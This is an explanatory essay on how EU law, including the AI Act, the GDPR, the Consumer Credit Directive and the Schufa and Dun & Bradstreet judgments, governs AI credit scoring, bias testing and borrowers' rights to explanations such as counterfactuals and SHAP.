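Article 4a now allows a bank that licenses a scoring model to use sensitive data to test the model on its own applicants, but does not require it to. A bank that only buys scores probably cannot rely on this exception, because it is unlikely to count as a deployer. The bank also cannot pass the sensitive data to the agency that built the model. Sex and age are not among the GDPR's special categories of data, so a lender can compare women with men without relying on Article 4a.

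### What the studies found

Langenbucher's evidence comes mostly from the United States and predates the adopted Act. The result most favourable to AI is from a simulation that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published in 2019, based on Upstart's own data. The Bureau had given Upstart a "no-action letter", a conditional assurance that it would not take action over the company's model. In the simulation, the model approved 27% more applicants than a hypothetical traditional model, at interest rates 16% lower on average. The Bureau reported no disparities for minorities, women or people aged 62 and over.

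Langenbucher questioned the benchmark because the Bureau asked whether borrowers did better with Upstart than with a traditional lender, whereas discrimination law compares groups with each other. Black applicants were still less likely to be approved than white applicants and paid higher fees and interest. She was more positive about the renewed letter of 2020, which required Upstart to monitor its model and look for less discriminatory alternatives. She thought such monitoring could become central to future regulation.

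She also criticised the Student Borrower Protection Center's 2020 test, in which otherwise identical applicants from three colleges received different offers from Upstart. In her view, the testers should have rerun the model without the college, because the other variables might have led to the same prices. The test shows that the college affected the offers, but with three applications to one lender, it cannot show how large the effect usually is or whether removing the variable would help.

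The mortgage study, published by Robert Bartlett and colleagues in 2022, has a stronger design. Two government-sponsored companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, guarantee many US mortgages for a fee that depends only on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the property's value. Since the guarantee protects the lender against default, borrowers who match on these two measures should pay the same interest rate. Yet Hispanic and Black borrowers paid 7.9 basis points (0.079 percentage points) more on loans to buy a home and 3.6 basis points more when refinancing. The larger markup costs about $158 a year on a $200,000 loan. The extra interest totaled $765 million a year across all these borrowers.

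This is weak evidence against algorithms, because online lenders that used them charged smaller markups, of 5.3 and 2.0 basis points. The researchers suspected that minority borrowers compared fewer offers. Also, the study measures prices, and software that only sets prices may fall outside the high-risk listing.

A study by Andreas Fuster and colleagues (2022) found that a machine-learning model gave US borrowers only slightly better access to mortgages and widened the differences in interest rates between groups. About as many Black borrowers lost as gained under the model.

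European researchers have begun to test possible corrections. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (2026) uses 20,000 anonymised applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. It compares logistic regression with two types of machine-learning model, each with and without adjustments for fairness. One adjustment, reweighing, gives some past cases more influence during training. Comparisons like this can show how much a correction reduces accuracy. A provider needs to know this before it can call the remaining risk acceptable.

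### Flaws that the checks may miss

Langenbucher gives a medical example of a flaw that went unnoticed. US hospitals selected patients for extra care with an algorithm that used the yearly cost of patients' treatment to measure how ill they were. Hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. Outside researchers found the problem when a hospital gave them its data, and they published their results in 2019.

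Article 10 of the Act might catch such a mistake, because it requires providers to formulate their assumptions about what the data measure. A reviewer can then question the assumption that cost shows illness. The hospital algorithm's programmers had chosen cost themselves, but Langenbucher warns that the check becomes much harder when a model selects and weights the variables.

Even a known flaw in the data may have no good remedy. Langenbucher imagines a model trained on data from a time when married women could borrow only with their husband's signature. Many other variables would be correlated with marital status, so deleting it would not be enough. The lender could fit the model separately to women who borrow alone, but the model would have few past loans to learn from, so its predictions for them would be less precise for some time.

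### Turning a right into a number

Langenbucher says supervisors must quantify violations of fundamental rights, and the invented lender shows why they will struggle to do so. Before the lender deleted part-time work as a variable, its model was fair by the benchmark of treating equal risks equally, since it rejected every part-timer and accepted every full-timer of either sex. But it rejected 352 of the 928 women who would have repaid (38%), compared with 88 of the 952 men who would have repaid (9%). A real lender could not calculate these percentages directly, because it never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

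In *Is algorithmic credit scoring a 'high risk'?*, written while the Act was still a proposal, the former DZ Bank manager Milkau favours the first benchmark. He uses a simple model that scores people on income alone. Women score lower on average because they earn less, but he argues that this correlation cannot show whether the model is unfair. He says lenders need causal methods to show that sex has no influence of its own, and he sees no risk to fundamental rights if people in similar economic situations get similar results. He is right that a gap in scores does not prove discrimination. But indirect discrimination can occur even when sex has no influence of its own, so a court could still ask whether another method would predict defaults equally well with a smaller gap.

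Supervisors must also balance the applicant's rights against other rights, such as the lender's freedom to choose its customers. ACPR also notes a tension between banking rules, which often protect customers by stopping banks from lending to them, and the AI Act, which puts more emphasis on the danger of exclusion.

### Compared with a loan officer

Langenbucher acknowledged in 2023 that lenders might prefer an imprecise model to none, especially if it does better than biased loan officers with limited judgement. The smaller markups at algorithmic mortgage lenders give this argument some support. It is weaker if the model learned from the officers' past decisions, because the model may have copied their bias. Even where the argument justifies using a flawed model, Article 9 requires the provider to reduce the model's risks as far as technically feasible, however badly loan officers did before.

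## What a borrower can demand after a poor score

Someone with a poor credit score may want to check the data behind it, learn how to improve it or prepare a lawsuit. The 2021 proposal for the AI Act did not help with any of this because, as Langenbucher objected in January 2023, it imposed duties on providers and users but left borrowers out. In *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Services*, with notes updated in July 2024, she still wrote that the Act does not include private enforcement through litigation.

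### Article 86 and the abandoned liability law

The adopted Act gives borrowers a little more. Under Article 85, anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the market surveillance authority. Article 86, which the legislators added late, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of a high-risk system. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it based the decision on the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A borrower who learns this way that the bank relied on a debt she never had must use other laws to make the bank reconsider.

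Borrowers probably cannot use Article 86 before December 2027. The article applies only to high-risk systems, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, though it did not postpone Article 86 itself.

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which Langenbucher noted would ease claims for damages. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases courts would also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year. Borrowers who suspect discrimination therefore still face the difficulties of proof that the directive would have reduced.

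Langenbucher expects Article 86 mostly to fill gaps. In *Explainable AI as a Component of Building Trust*, a chapter she finished in October 2025 or later, she points out that the article largely repeats the GDPR and, under Article 86(3), applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. How much it adds therefore depends on the rights the borrower already has under the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive.

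### The Schufa judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Before December 2023 it was unclear whether either rule applied to scoring agencies, which calculate scores but leave the lending decision to the bank.

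The case that settled this began when a consumer asked Schufa to disclose data related to a credit score. According to European Law Blog's *The ECJ's First Landmark Case on Automated Decision-Making* (2023), the data protection authority in Hesse considered Schufa's calculation compliant with German law. The dispute reached the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's Court of Justice whether calculating a score is itself an automated decision.

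On 7 December 2023 the Court held that the score is itself a decision if it is of "paramount importance" for what the lender does, rejecting Schufa's argument that only the lender decides. The Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score leads to a refusal in nearly all cases. The Court also wanted to close a gap in borrowers' access to an explanation. On Schufa's reading, the agency would not have to give one because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

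The Court read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the consumer does nothing. Article 22 exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the consumer has explicitly agreed to, or that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. The Court left the judges in Wiesbaden to decide whether the German rules on scoring met the conditions for the last exemption.

The day after the judgment, Langenbucher's *The European Court of Justice Tightens the Requirements for Credit Scoring* drew attention to the Court's brief remark that scoring agencies must also explain the "logic involved". She doubted that an agency with a black-box model could often do so. She also mentioned a way around the judgment, which was for lenders to consider enough other factors that the score would not be of paramount importance. Schufa had encouraged its customers to do this. If a bank does so,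 the borrower may lose the right to an explanation from the agency, even if the score still counted against the borrower.

Langenbucher wondered whether courts would demand details of the method or something closer to American practice. In the US, a lender that refuses credit must state its specific reasons so the applicant can check for discrimination. But she wrote in her 2025 chapter that US regulators have struggled to get more than highly standardised statements from lenders.

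### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice addressed what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused to extend an Austrian woman's contract because the scoring agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as unable to afford €10 a month. When she asked the agency for her score, it sent her one that showed excellent creditworthiness. She asked how it had calculated the score that the phone company must have received, but the agency refused to tell her, citing trade secrets.

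Langenbucher and Bauer (2025), in *Explaining credit scores*, describe what an expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the agency should give the woman it had scored. This included the personal data behind each variable, the value the agency had assigned to her for each, and exactly how the model turned these values into a score. The expert also wanted her to get a list of other people the agency had scored under the same rules.

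The Court of Justice requires the agency to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the borrower's data, in a form she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, but the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how much different data would have changed her score. The agency cannot refuse outright by citing trade secrets. If it relies on them, it must show the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which decides how much she may see.

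Langenbucher and Kevin Bauer, who works on AI in business and economics at Goethe University, were not sure that the Court's ruling helped consumers. They thought it had ruled out access to the formula, which experts could use to explain the model more simply, audit it and help consumers sue. But the Court held only that a formula is not a sufficient explanation, which leaves open whether a consumer could also demand the formula. Nine months later, they interpreted the consumer's right more broadly in a white paper with two colleagues, Bauer, Gill and colleagues' *Explaining Explainability* (2025). It argues that the right could in principle cover even a model's learned parameters, if these help the person understand and contest the result.

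A German court has since required more detail. Bauer and colleagues report that in 2025 the Regional Court of Bayreuth ordered a credit bureau to disclose how much weight each piece of data had and what the score would have been without it. These answers can be misleading when several variables carry the same information, because leaving out one of them may hardly change the score.

### Three rights compared

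Under Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, a lender that uses automated processing to assess creditworthiness must also explain the assessment on request, listen to the borrower's point of view and review the decision. The German rules implementing the directive have applied since 20 November 2026.

The right applies even when the processing is not fully automated, so Martin and Müller describe it as broader than the GDPR's in *Credit scoring and AI*, their slides for the European consumer organisation BEUC. They also criticise the German draft bill for not specifying what a lender has to explain. Langenbucher notes that the directive covers only the relationship between lender and borrower, so scoring agencies fall outside it.

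| Right | Whom it binds | What triggers it | What the borrower gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 22 and 15(1)(h) | Whoever makes the automated decision, including an agency whose score is of paramount importance | A fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Information about the logic involved, human intervention and a chance to contest the decision |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | An explanation of the assessment, a chance to comment and a review |
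| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | A decision based on a high-risk AI system that the borrower considers harmful to health, safety or fundamental rights | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

Article 86 of the AI Act can help a borrower when a bank runs a licensed AI model and a loan officer makes the final decision. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR may not help because the decision is not fully automated, but Article 86 requires only that the bank based its decision on the model's output. For consumer loans, though, Article 86 adds little because the Consumer Credit Directive already entitles the borrower to an explanation.

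Suppose the bank buys a finished score from an agency, and the loan officer weighs it against the applicant's income and savings. The score is then arguably not of paramount importance, in which case the borrower cannot use the GDPR right against the agency. Article 86 may not help either, because under the Commission's draft guidelines the agency is the deployer here, but the bank takes the decision. Only the directive clearly helps, and it gives the borrower a right against the bank, which may not know how the agency calculated the score. The Court of Justice had tried to close this gap in the Schufa case. The directive covers only credit, so it does not help a tenant or phone customer.

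### The score as a signal

Langenbucher bases her case for stronger rights on her view of the score as a signal from the borrower to the bank. In *Financial Profiling*, which she summarised in March 2025, she argued that a signal is useful to its sender only if the sender understands it and knows how to improve it. In her view, neither the GDPR nor the AI Act fully achieves this. She proposed transparency rights that would let people adapt their behaviour and decide when to use their profile. These include "black-box rights" for models that nobody can readily interpret.

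Lenders can object that borrowers will game the system. Langenbucher explains in her 2025 chapter that if anyone can imitate a good borrower at no cost, everyone will send the same signal and lenders will learn nothing from the score, which economists call a pooling equilibrium. Companies might also start to hide the digital traces of their products if owning them lowered customers' scores.

The objection that borrowers will game their scores is stronger for some variables than for others. Paying off a debt improves a borrower's score and makes her a safer customer, but deleting a dating app only improves her score, so fear of gaming can justify secrecy about the app but not about the debt. According to the white paper, people with more financial knowledge will be better at adjusting the visible variables without reducing their risk, while others may misunderstand the explanation or give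 up on credit.

### What a counterfactual explanation looks like

Langenbucher thinks that consumers are often best served by a "counterfactual explanation", a statement of which changes in their data would have produced a different score. This is close to what the Court suggested in Dun & Bradstreet. If x is the borrower's data, f the scoring model and t the score she needs, the method looks for altered data x′ that

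minimises d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ t

where d measures how far the altered data are from the real ones. In practice, software changes some of the values, runs the model again and keeps the smallest changes that reach the target. It needs only the model's answers, so it works with any type of model and does not reveal the whole formula.

Bauer and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose score of 640 is too low for a loan. A program called DiCE, which looks for several different solutions, might tell him that he would score above 700 if he earned 60,000 instead of 40,000 (the white paper names no currency), or if he used 30% of his available credit instead of 85%. He might also succeed by opening fewer new accounts and building a longer credit history.

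The best-known alternative, SHAP, divides a score into contributions from each variable. In another example from the white paper, the average score is 650 and Alice scores 720. Her high income adds 30 points, the absence of late payments 25, her low debt relative to income 20 and her long credit history 10. A recently opened account lowers her score by 10 points and heavy use of her credit by 5, for a net gain of 70. Alice can see from this why she did well, but not what would happen if she changed something. Increasing a variable that contributed positively might not raise her score further. Langenbucher considers SHAP more useful to supervisors and consumer groups, who can combine the results for many applicants to look for discrimination.

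Counterfactuals also have problems, as Langenbucher shows with an example from Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning. A model gives a woman a 24.2% chance of getting the score she wants, and she wants to know how to raise it above 50%. The software lists its ten best suggestions. Some of the advice is practical, such as choosing a shorter loan. But seven of the ten suggestions require her to become "skilled", which may not be possible for her, seven require her to be younger, and four require her to be a man. Since she cannot lower her age, at most three of the ten can help her.

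The suggestions she cannot follow could still be useful to her lawyer. If becoming a man helps her reach the target, the model may be treating women worse. The list does not prove this, because each suggestion can combine several changes. If the agency removed everything she cannot change, she would get better advice but lose the best clue that she had a case.

Langenbucher cites research showing that small changes to the model can invalidate an earlier explanation, and that slightly different data can lead to entirely different suggestions. None of the three rights obliges a lender to approve a borrower who has followed such suggestions.

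### Who can check the explanation

A company that explains its own score can choose among many correct explanations. In March 2025, Langenbucher and Bauer warned that it has reason to pick the ones that make it look good. The white paper describes how a bank might tell a rejected applicant to earn more and leave out a counterfactual that reveals an illegal pattern. SHAP gives the company similar freedom, because its results depend on which group of people the company uses for comparison. By choosing a convenient group, a company could make the influence of gender look smaller than it is. The borrower cannot detect any of this without access to the model.

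The Court of Justice relies on authorities and courts to examine disputed information, but Langenbucher doubts that they have the technical knowledge to do so. Procedure is another obstacle. According to the white paper, Austria's data protection authority can inspect trade secrets without showing them to the consumer, whereas in Germany people can enforce Article 15 only in the civil courts. A German civil court can order the parties to keep information confidential but cannot hide it from the opposing side. The white paper overstates the difficulty in Germany, since the Schufa case itself went through a data protection authority and an administrative court. But the confidentiality problem does arise when a borrower sues a credit agency directly.

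Bauer and colleagues think this risk has shaped what Schufa does. They report that it uses only logistic regression and gradient tree boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees. They also report that it gives consumers simplified explanations and reserves the full details for data protection authorities. According to PwC Legal, Schufa introduced a new scoring model in 2026, along with a free online account where people can see their data and current score. The account makes errors in the data easier to find, but it does not let an outsider test whether an explanation is complete.

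The white paper's solution is an intermediary that would hold the scoring models, their training data and the documentation. Borrowers would get a report on their own score, with the main factors and some counterfactuals, and supervisors would get a report on the model as a whole. The companies would keep their trade secrets. The intermediary could be a public agency or a private firm that companies pay. An agency would be more independent but perhaps slow and short of experts, while a firm would have a conflict of interest.

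Using an intermediary would deal with selective explanations better than any existing right, but it would be hard to set up. The training data contain personal information, and the GDPR limits its use for new purposes. Storing many companies' models and data in one place would also create a security risk, for which the white paper proposes elaborate safeguards. A lender would still have to provide its own explanation, and the borrower could use any difference between that and the intermediary's explanation to claim damages. Lenders therefore have a reason to resist the idea, even though this would be one of its main benefits for borrowers.

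### Too few rights or too many rules

Judith Arnal looks at the same laws from the side of those who have to comply. In *Unfit for purpose* (2025), she argues that the Schufa judgment exposed widely used scoring practices to greater legal scrutiny, and that the AI Act then added a parallel set of duties. In her view, these duties overlap and sometimes conflict with those under the GDPR, which threatens legal certainty and innovation in credit markets. She also thinks that lenders will struggle to rely on the GDPR's exceptions for consent and contractual necessity, and that regulators could overregulate well-established statistical models by treating them as AI.

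The overlap is less of a problem for explanations than for the rest of the Act, because Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides the right. Arnal's point about the exceptions is harder to answer. If Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits a decisive score unless an exception applies, and two of the three exceptions are doubtful, an agency can operate only if its national legislator permits it.

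Arnal and Langenbucher both favour rules written specifically for credit scoring. Arnal mainly wants them to give scoring a stable legal basis, interpreted the same way across the EU, while Langenbucher wants to regulate the agencies and make borrowers' rights enforceable. Arnal stresses the uncertainty that the Schufa judgment created for lenders. Langenbucher praised the Court for widening the definition of an automated decision but regretted that gaps in enforcement remained.

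Germany's new section 37a, which makes an exception for scoring, partly achieves what Arnal proposes, but only in one member state. Agencies still write the required explanations themselves, and borrowers cannot compare them with the model.
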